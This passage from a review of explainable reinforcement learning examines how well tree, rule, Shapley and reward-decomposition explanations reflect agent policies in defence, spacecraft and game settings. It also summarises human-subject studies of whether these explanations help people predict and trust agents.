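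MIXTAPE also represents policies as state machines, which Kitware says were particularly valuable for understanding failures. State machines can mislead, as the minimised Pong machine did. The tool also groups agents on a team by their network activity to find out when they coordinate. But two agents standing side by side receive similar inputs, so their networks may be in similar states even if neither takes the other into account. A better test would be to move one agent unexpectedly and check whether its partner adapts.

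Kitware has begun trying out a language model that describes an agent's behaviour from game footage. These descriptions could save a staff hours of watching replays. But the footage doesn't show what happens inside the network, so any reasons in the descriptions would be guesses based on visible behaviour.

Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, a summary of the project's first phase, says the project combines so many methods because existing explanation algorithms are often tied to one application. A common platform could make them easier to compare. Kitware has released the core components as open source, so outside researchers could themselves measure the fidelity of the explanations.

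### What influences an action and what decides success

*Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to explain a PPO agent that controls a high-speed vehicle. The work was a collaboration between George Mason University, Purdue University and Sandia National Laboratories. The agent sets the vehicle's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. In an emergency, the vehicle starts at 3 km per second and has to descend from 30 km to level flight at 3 km as quickly as possible.

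In slides on the same work, Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021) report Shapley values for 1,000 simulated trajectories. Altitude and velocity had the most influence on the chosen angle, while time and the slope of the flight path had the least. They did not test whether this ranking matches the network's behaviour, for example by changing only the altitude and checking that the angle changes as predicted. The test matters because altitude and velocity both change as the vehicle descends, and Shapley values are unreliable for correlated inputs. The slides also list the distance to the target among the agent's inputs, but the Shapley analysis includes time instead, so it may not cover everything the agent responded to.

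The robustness tests are more informative for a planner. When Raz and colleagues varied the starting altitude, the agent succeeded every time only if the altitude was within 5% of normal. They also gave the vehicle sudden pushes. Moderate pushes in the first 20 seconds had no effect, but the agent couldn't recover from one between 25 and 30 seconds. These tests are interventions that show when the plan fails, but not why.

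The timing of a push thus decided whether the mission succeeded, although time had little influence on the angle the agent chose. A condition can be critical to the outcome without affecting the agent's choice. A staff that read the Shapley ranking as a list of what matters to the mission would overlook the dangerous five seconds.

The study also compared the agent's path with one from optimal control, a mathematical method for finding the best path, and found that the agent came close. This comparison assesses the agent, not the explanation. The study could not measure a return gap because it has no surrogate that flies the vehicle in the network's place.

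Related work at Purdue explains outcomes directly. In *Mission Engineering and Design using Real-Time Strategy Games*, Mall, Dachowicz and colleagues (2021) arranged matches in microRTS, a simple strategy game, between identical agents with unequal starting conditions, so any systematic advantage had to come from those conditions. They trained an image-processing network to predict the probability of a win and used Shapley values to find which features of the game affected its predictions. They then made three changes to a balanced game and observed which features became important.

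Mall and colleagues report that their network successfully predicted the probability of winning and that they could estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. These estimates could help planners compare starting positions or decide where to run more simulations. But the network they explain predicts the winner and chooses no actions, so its accuracy does not show how closely it matches a policy. It might correctly link an early lead in resources to victory even if the agents ignored resources when choosing their moves.

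### Army studies of explanation

The US Army has studied explanation for agents that inform mission planners. In *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents*, Shukla, Dozier and Henslee (2024) regard these agents' inability to explain their actions as a major barrier to adoption, especially in defence. They aim to understand how agents behave in an operational setting and to discuss explanation from the viewpoint of different roles in decision-making. Dividing the problem by role is sensible, since a developer looking for a fault and a commander approving a plan need different explanations. In the abstract, they name no explanation technique and give no result for any of the three standards.

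Offline agents learn from recorded data without trying new actions. If planners ask about a situation that is rare in the records, the network will still produce an action and an explanation method will still produce a reason for it, but the training data may offer little support for the action. A useful explanation would therefore include how close the situation is to the recorded ones.

In 2025, much of the evaluation of explainable reinforcement learning remained to be done. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Multi-Domain Combat Simulation*, the High Performance Computing Modernization Program's description of a 2025 internship project at an Army research laboratory in Vicksburg, calls the field under-explored, especially in defence. The intern had about ten weeks to set up an agent in a combat simulation, apply explanation techniques, and evaluate in writing how well they explain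 the agent's actions and whether they make the agent easier for users to understand. The description is a plan and contains no findings.

### Evidence from spacecraft

Spacecraft operators also plan with limited resources and can't easily intervene when something goes wrong. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, searched the literature up to October 2026 and reviewed 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to such missions. They put each paper into one category according to how its researchers tested the system:

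| Main form of testing | Papers |
|---|---|
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 |
| Simulation with random variations or unfamiliar conditions | 52 |
| High-fidelity simulation | 6 |
| Checks of onboard processors or flight software | 2 |
| Simulation connected to real control hardware | 5 |
| Physical testbeds on the ground | 4 |
| Spaceflight | 3 |

The three spaceflight papers describe only two demonstrations. On a small satellite, a learned policy pointed the craft accurately enough in all seven trials. On the International Space Station, a free-flying robot aborted its first attempt to redock and succeeded on the second, which an operator had to start. Both policies controlled movement, whereas the mission-level scheduling systems in the review have run only in simulation. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one of those systems would therefore describe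 an agent that has not been used in flight.

Simulation results show why planners are interested. In one study of a satellite that photographs targets on request, trained agents took about 10 milliseconds per decision, so planners could change an assumption and see a new schedule almost immediately. When requests were dense and evenly spread, the agents beat the best schedule that a conventional optimiser found in an hour. They reached about 80% of a theoretical upper limit, but only 68% when requests clustered around cities, so answers to "what if" questions may become less reliable as conditions change.

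Lu and colleagues emphasise that many of these systems are hybrids, whose performance depends on the whole system and not on the learned policy alone. In some scheduling systems, a network selects a request, a fixed rule decides when to carry it out, and a filter removes forbidden options. A satellite may therefore skip a target because the network selected another, because the rule found no free time, or because the filter excluded it. A surrogate of the network would help explain only the first case. In the other two, the planner can read the exact reason from the rule or filter, if the system records which component made the decision.

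The review also treats dependable behaviour as a property of the whole system. For deployment, it recommends consistent reporting of mission completion, broken constraints, fallback behaviour, response time, memory use and computation. It does not list the fidelity of explanations, so an operator who intends to rely on explanations would have to add that measure. The operator would need to test fidelity on the complete system, with its filters and fallback controllers switched on, because those can change the action the network outputs.

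## Modelling agents for teammates, opponents and trainees

A planning staff studies an agent before deciding whether to use it, but a teammate or opponent has to act at the same time as the agent. To do so, they need an agent model, which predicts what the agent will do next. A tree or program extracted from a policy network can serve as an agent model. It can predict the agent's actions well and still be a poor explanation of how the network chooses them.

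### Predicting an agent without explaining it

A decision tree becomes a more useful agent model if each leaf stores how often every action occurred there, and not just the most common action. Suppose trainees have to defend two depots against a trained agent. In the leaf that covers the present situation, the agent attacked the northern depot in 70 of 100 recorded cases and the southern one in 30. The trainees' best response x is the one with the highest value of

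sum over a of P(a | s) × V(x, a)

where P(a | s) is the predicted probability of the agent's action a in state s, and V(x, a) is the value of responding with x if the agent does a. If the northern depot holds 10 tonnes of supplies and the southern one 30, guarding the north saves 0.7 × 10 = 7 tonnes on average, and guarding the south saves 0.3 × 30 = 9. The trainees should guard the south, even though the attack will probably come in the north. A tree that gave only the most common action would have the same fidelity but would point them to the wrong depot.

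The 70% could mean that the network chooses at random, or that it always attacks the north by day and the south by night but the tree doesn't test the time. The percentages are equally accurate on average in both cases, but in the second the defenders could do much better by taking the time of day into account.

An agent model can even rely on the wrong input, as long as that input is closely correlated with the right one, as the opponent's position is with the ball's in Pong. Someone who only watches the game could use such a model safely, but acting on its predictions changes the game, and the correlation may then break down. For example, if the trainees start guarding the south every time, the agent will meet situations that are rare in the recordings, and the old percentages may no longer hold. Causal faithfulness therefore matters for agent models too, at least for the inputs that the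 user's actions will change.

### Modelling from behaviour alone

People who have the network can run it on any state, use it to label a student's mistakes as DAgger does, change one input at a time, or edit its internal activity. With an opponent, the modeller normally has no access to the network, only recordings of what the opponent did, and so must rely on behaviour cloning, which is weak in unfamiliar states. The modeller also may not know what the opponent could see or what it had stored in memory.

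Recordings may also fit two explanations equally well, as the human pilots' drone flights fitted both the battery rule and the distance rule. An engineer with access to the network could settle this in seconds by changing the battery input. Someone without the network would have to force an opponent's drone to hover, or wait for one to take off half charged.

The number of engagements also limits confidence in a model. If a model correctly predicts an opponent's main decision in each of 20 separate engagements, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the opponent doesn't change its policy.

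People are the clearest example of agents we can study only through their behaviour. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) studies a computer task in which people pay to uncover hidden rewards on a map before choosing a route. Its algorithm, Human-Interpret, fits logical formulas to the recorded clicks and translates them into English, using a dictionary of basic concepts that researchers write in advance. In a separate project, Jain and colleagues had inspected people's clicks by hand and listed 79 strategies. Human-Interpret described four of these, which covered half of the relevant cases. Its descriptions were about as easy to understand as the handwritten ones. Unlike these clicks, an opponent's moves usually don't reveal which information the opponent looked at before deciding.

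### Rules for what a team does and when

For teams, the trees from MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER predict each member's next action. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, instead describe the whole team's behaviour over an episode as a short timetable. Their method needs only recordings, so in principle it could also describe an opposing team. It works as follows:

1. Record 1,000 episodes of the trained team.
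2. Store each event as a combination of agent, action and time, and group similar events and similar episodes. A type of neural network whose stored patterns people can read out directly does this grouping.
3. Divide an episode into short intervals, and average the stored events in each interval to find the typical actions.
4. Keep an action only if at least two agents perform it, and merge intervals with the same actions.

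In one test scenario, from a version of StarCraft II, four tanks have to defeat an enemy force and reach a target. The method reduced 37,647 events to 8,012 patterns and 48 typical episodes. Under the resulting rules, the tanks move west for three steps, spread out north and south for three, move west again for three, and then advance east for three. From step 13 they all fire at enemy 1, then at enemies 4, 2 and 3.

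Wai and colleagues then had the tanks follow these rules in place of the network, in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. They also tested altered versions of the rules:

| What controls the tanks | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original network | 93.7% |
| Extracted rules | 93.2% |
| Rules with "south, north" changed to "west, north" at step 4 | 88.1% |
| Rules with "west" changed to "north, west" at step 8 | 69.9% |
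| Rules without the spreading moves | 19.8% |

The paper's abstract describes the result as 93% of the original performance, but 93.2% is the rules' own win rate, which is 99.5% of the network's. Wai and colleagues treat this near-zero return gap as evidence that the rules are faithful to the network, but they don't report how often the network takes the action that the rules prescribe.

The rules don't mention the state of the game, so the tanks fire at enemy 1 at step 13 wherever it is. This works because the scenario has little randomness, just as fixed sequences of moves were enough to win the Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied. The win rates therefore don't show how much the network's moves depend on the enemies. Moving an enemy at the start and comparing the network's moves with those in the rules would show this. Wai and colleagues also extracted rules for two tasks in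 which objects start in random places, but they don't report testing whether those rules can control an agent.

The results under the altered rules show that spreading out is vital to winning this scenario, which is useful to an instructor. But because the network itself wasn't altered, they don't show that it spreads out for that reason.

In a user study, 31 people watched ten episodes, first without the explanations and then with them. Their median ratings for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5. One statement they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", which they could check against the video but not against the network. Nobody asked them to predict what the tanks would do next.

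### Summaries for teams without a common clock

A timetable suits a team whose actions are always synchronised. But in a decentralised team, each agent follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, so the order of events varies from run to run. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises such a run as a Hasse diagram, which shows only the parts of the order that are certain.

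Suppose robot 1 clears rubble and robot 2 puts out a fire, then they rescue a victim together, while robot 3 delivers supplies. The algorithm takes each robot's list of completed tasks, draws one node per task, and labels it with the robots that took part. It then draws an arrow from each task to the next task on the same robot's list and deletes any arrow that the others already imply. Arrows lead from the rubble and fire tasks to the rescue. No arrow connects the rubble and fire tasks to each other, because neither robot's list shows which came first.

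The method can also answer questions such as when robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim. It compares diagrams from many runs and looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the points where the rescue happens from those where it doesn't. It then describes tasks with a known place in the order as things that "must" happen first, and tasks with an unknown place as things that "may" need to happen. The answer might be that someone must clear the rubble and put out the fire, and that robot 3 may need to deliver the supplies.

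"Must" is too strong, because it means only that the fire was out before every recorded rescue. The robots might still start a rescue while the fire was burning. Running the policies with a fire that nobody can put out would test this. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question had 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, so it would hardly help anyone predict the robots.

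For nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has eight nodes, compared with 534 in the baseline, which draws a separate graph for each robot. But each diagram covers one run, while the baseline covers 100. In this setting, the 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so understanding one diagram explains only one run.

Boggess and colleagues tested both parts on people, and each participant used both their method and the baseline. Effect sizes here are the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the individual improvements.

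| What people used | Participants | Correct answers | Effect size | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20 | 4.25 of 6, against 3.1 with the baseline | 0.96 | No significant difference |
| Answers to "when" questions | 21 | Higher than with the baseline | 2.16 | Higher, for the three types together |
| Answers to "why not" questions | 21 | Higher than with the baseline | 2.96 | |
| Answers to "what next" questions | 21 | Higher than with the baseline | 2.69 | |

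These effects are very large, and they concern prediction, which most studies of explanations neglect. But the baseline lists only conditions that are certain, so people who used it often lacked information they needed to answer correctly. The results show that including the uncertain conditions helps. Every participant had an explanation, so the results don't show how much better people predict with one than without.

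### What an air-combat agent is trying to gain

A pilot who flies with or against a trained agent might predict it better by knowing which rewards drive its actions. In a 2024 simulation of close air combat, researchers split the agent's reward into three parts: pointing at the target, staying behind it, and being at a good distance from it. They trained a separate Q-function for each part, and the agent picks the action with the highest total across the three. These Q-values estimate future rewards, whereas MIXTAPE's charts for after-action review show rewards already earned. Because the Q-values determine the action directly, no surrogate is involved, but the agent has to be built this way from the start.

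To describe the policy as a whole, the researchers divided the possible positions into offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on regions and calculated each part's average share of the total in each region. In one set of regions, pointing at the target had the largest share everywhere except in the neutral region, where staying behind the target did.

The component that makes up the largest share of an action's value does not always determine the agent's choice. Suppose the values for pointing, staying behind and distance are 50, 25 and 10 for a left turn, and 50, 20 and 10 for a right turn. Pointing makes up 59% of the left turn's total of 85, but it is the same for both turns, so the agent turns left because of the 5-point difference in staying behind. This case is plausible because the researchers noticed that the values for rejected actions were often close to those for the chosen one.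 The differences in component values between the best two actions would be a better guide to the agent's choice than the shares.

In the simulated fights used for evaluation, mirror-image positions should have produced mirror-image behaviour, but both the shares and the flying differed. From one starting position, the agent turned and closed in on a target flying straight ahead, but from the mirror image it turned and never got close. Twenty seconds into the failed run, the total favoured slowing down, mainly because of the value for staying behind, while the value for distance favoured speeding up. An engineer can use these values to find a fault in the policy. Testing whether they also help pilots would mean comparing the predictions of pilots who see them with those of pilots who only watch the agent fly.

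### Following a tree, a list or a network by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list (a tree in which one answer to each test leads straight to an action) and a small neural network. For each policy, the participants worked out which action it gave in five states, then rated how usable and interpretable it was.

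Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network. The type of policy accounts for about 58% of the variation within participants' ratings (calculated from the published statistics). Participants were also faster with the tree and the list, and the order of the three policies by time was nearly the same across participants (an agreement of 0.87, where 1 means the same order for everyone).

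The comparison favoured the network, because Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights and removed its nonlinear steps. Participants who saw the full version afterwards said they would have given up on it. The study measured ratings and time, not the accuracy of participants' answers. As in the SILVER and ReShap studies, participants were working out what the model they were shown would do, so the results concern simulatability, not how well a surrogate predicts another network.

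Silva and colleagues produced their readable trees by rounding the policies they had trained. Rounding had little effect in cart-pole, but in LunarLander it lowered the tree's average return from 97.9 to −88, so anyone who used the rounded tree to predict the original policy's behaviour would have been badly misled.

### Explanations during teamwork

Working out an agent's action is harder in the middle of a job than at leisure. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested explanations in the video game Minecraft, where a simulated robot helps a person build a house. The robot gathers materials and makes tools, but only the person can build. Two small decision trees control the robot. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses this to choose the robot's action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, so the explanations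 match the policy perfectly, which is better than an extracted surrogate would do.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games with no explanation, with a short status message such as "Chop Birch Wood", or with the full trees. The game stopped every two minutes so they could answer questions. Explanations made no difference to how well people knew the current situation, which they could see on the screen. Both the messages and the trees helped people understand the robot's decisions, but the trees helped more. Only the trees made people significantly better at predicting what the robot would do next or under changed conditions. This effect was modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation within participants.

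In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house with the robot, once with each kind of explanation. Paleja and colleagues had found two clusters in how fast people built the house alone, and called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished sooner with the status messages than with the trees or no explanation, and were no faster with the trees than with no explanation. Experts took longer when they had explanations, and were also slower when the display included the robot's inferences about them as well as its own decision rule.

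Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative robot would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. This is plausible, but the groups are small and were defined from the data, so the difference between experts and novices needs to be replicated with groups defined in advance. Any team that works against the clock should still expect to lose some time, because people can't build while they are reading a tree.

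### Checking a whole set of rules

A person who can trace one decision may still be unable to tell whether a policy is safe. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always stay out of this area between steps 0 and 20" or "reach the flag at some point before step 20". Engineers use such rules to constrain what a robot may plan, and often call them interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed this, but none had tested it on people.

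In one study, 62 people checked rules for a game of capture the flag. Each saw 30 cases, with a starting position and a set of rules for each, and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some plans that obeyed them would lose, or no plan could obey them.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were more often right than wrong when the rules were valid (effect size 0.82) but more often wrong than right when the rules allowed a loss (−1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Rules that send a robot to the flag and home again but include no condition about the opponents would pass this check, because some of the permitted routes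 are safe.

Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some in English and some as decision trees. People liked the English version best, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Those more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). People were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (effect size 0.09), and the 13 who knew formal methods were very confident either way.

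The rules in this study limit what an agent may do without specifying each action, so they are harder to reason about than a policy in the form of a tree. Imagining every case is equally difficult for both, and should be left to a solver like the one that found the fault in Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree. A person who has to review rules without a solver could at least look for a plan that obeys them and still loses.

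### Accuracy, speed and trust

The studies measured different benefits, and success in one says little about the others:

| Study | Accuracy | Speed | Trust and other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wai and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Favourable, without a comparison group |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | Better | About the same | Trust no higher |
| Boggess and colleagues, answers | Better | About the same | Trust higher |
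| Silva and colleagues | Not reported | Faster than with a network | Trees and lists more usable |
| Paleja and colleagues, watching | Better predictions with trees | – | – |
| Paleja and colleagues, building | – | Novices faster with messages, experts slower | Trust higher with trees in one group |
| Siu and colleagues | Poor in every format | – | Confidence nearly unrelated to accuracy |

None of these studies directly shows trust rising while predictions stay the same. The house-building experiment comes closest. Among the 15 people who saw only the robot's own decision rule, trust was higher with the tree than with no explanation. People in both groups also rated the robot as more intelligent and felt closer to it when they had the trees. But the trees didn't help novices build faster, and explanations slowed experts down. Although participants believed they were working with three different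 robots, the robot's program was the same each time, so the higher ratings came from the display.

The people in the watching experiment predicted the robot better with the trees, so their extra trust may have been partly justified. To find out, researchers would have to measure trust and prediction in the same people and include some wrong explanations. If trust rises just as much with a wrong tree, the rise doesn't show that people understand the agent. In the study of team summaries, people answered more questions correctly but did not trust the summaries more.

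### Flowcharts for trainees

A trainee doesn't need to predict an agent in order to learn from it. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, present AI-Interpret, which turns a policy into a flowchart that people can follow. The original policy came from an exact calculation, not a neural network, but the method needs only a record of a policy's choices and a way to simulate the task:

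1. Run the policy and record its choices (64 runs per task in this study).
2. Describe each choice with true-or-false statements from a prepared list of 14,206, and group similar choices.
3. Search for short logical formulas, with at most five conditions in a row, that reproduce the choices. Measure each formula's return in simulation.
4. If the best formula earns a large enough share of the original return (the target was 70%), stop and keep the simplest one that does about equally well.
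5. Otherwise, drop the group of choices that is hardest to describe, and go back to step 3.

The researchers then translate the formula by hand into a flowchart of plain questions.

Step 5 of AI-Interpret is designed to leave out behaviour that is hard to put into words, as long as the return stays high enough. This makes the method suitable for teaching, because a trainee is better off without those complications. It is unsuitable for explaining the original policy, because someone who wanted to predict that policy would need to know about them.

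The task is the same kind that Human-Interpret used. A monkey climbs a tree with 12 hidden rewards on three levels, and the player can pay $1 to look at any of them before choosing a path. In one version, first-level rewards are between −$4 and $4, while third-level rewards are −$48, −$24, $24 or $48 with equal probability. The flowchart's instructions for this version are to look only at the third level and to stop after finding $48.

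This simple rule works well. The third level has six rewards, so the chance of finding at least one $48 is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%, and the player needs 3.3 looks on average. Someone who follows the rule and then takes the best path they have seen earns about $39.70 per round after paying for the looks. Choosing a path blindly earns nothing on average, and looking at all 12 rewards costs $12. Many people still find such tasks hard, and in a version where all three levels have the same range of rewards, even extensive practice doesn't bring them close to the best strategy.

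In three large experiments, one for each version of the task, people with a flowchart planned significantly better and made better decisions than people without one. In a fourth, flowcharts improved decisions more than conventional training, in which people got feedback on their performance and, after a mistake, learned what they should have done. Measuring people's decisions tests usefulness much more directly than asking whether they like an explanation.

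The experiments compared decisions made with and without a flowchart to consult, so they show that the flowchart helps people while they are using it, but not whether they remember it afterwards. An instructor who wants trainees to plan unaided would have to test them again later without the flowchart, preferably on a task where the large rewards are in different places.
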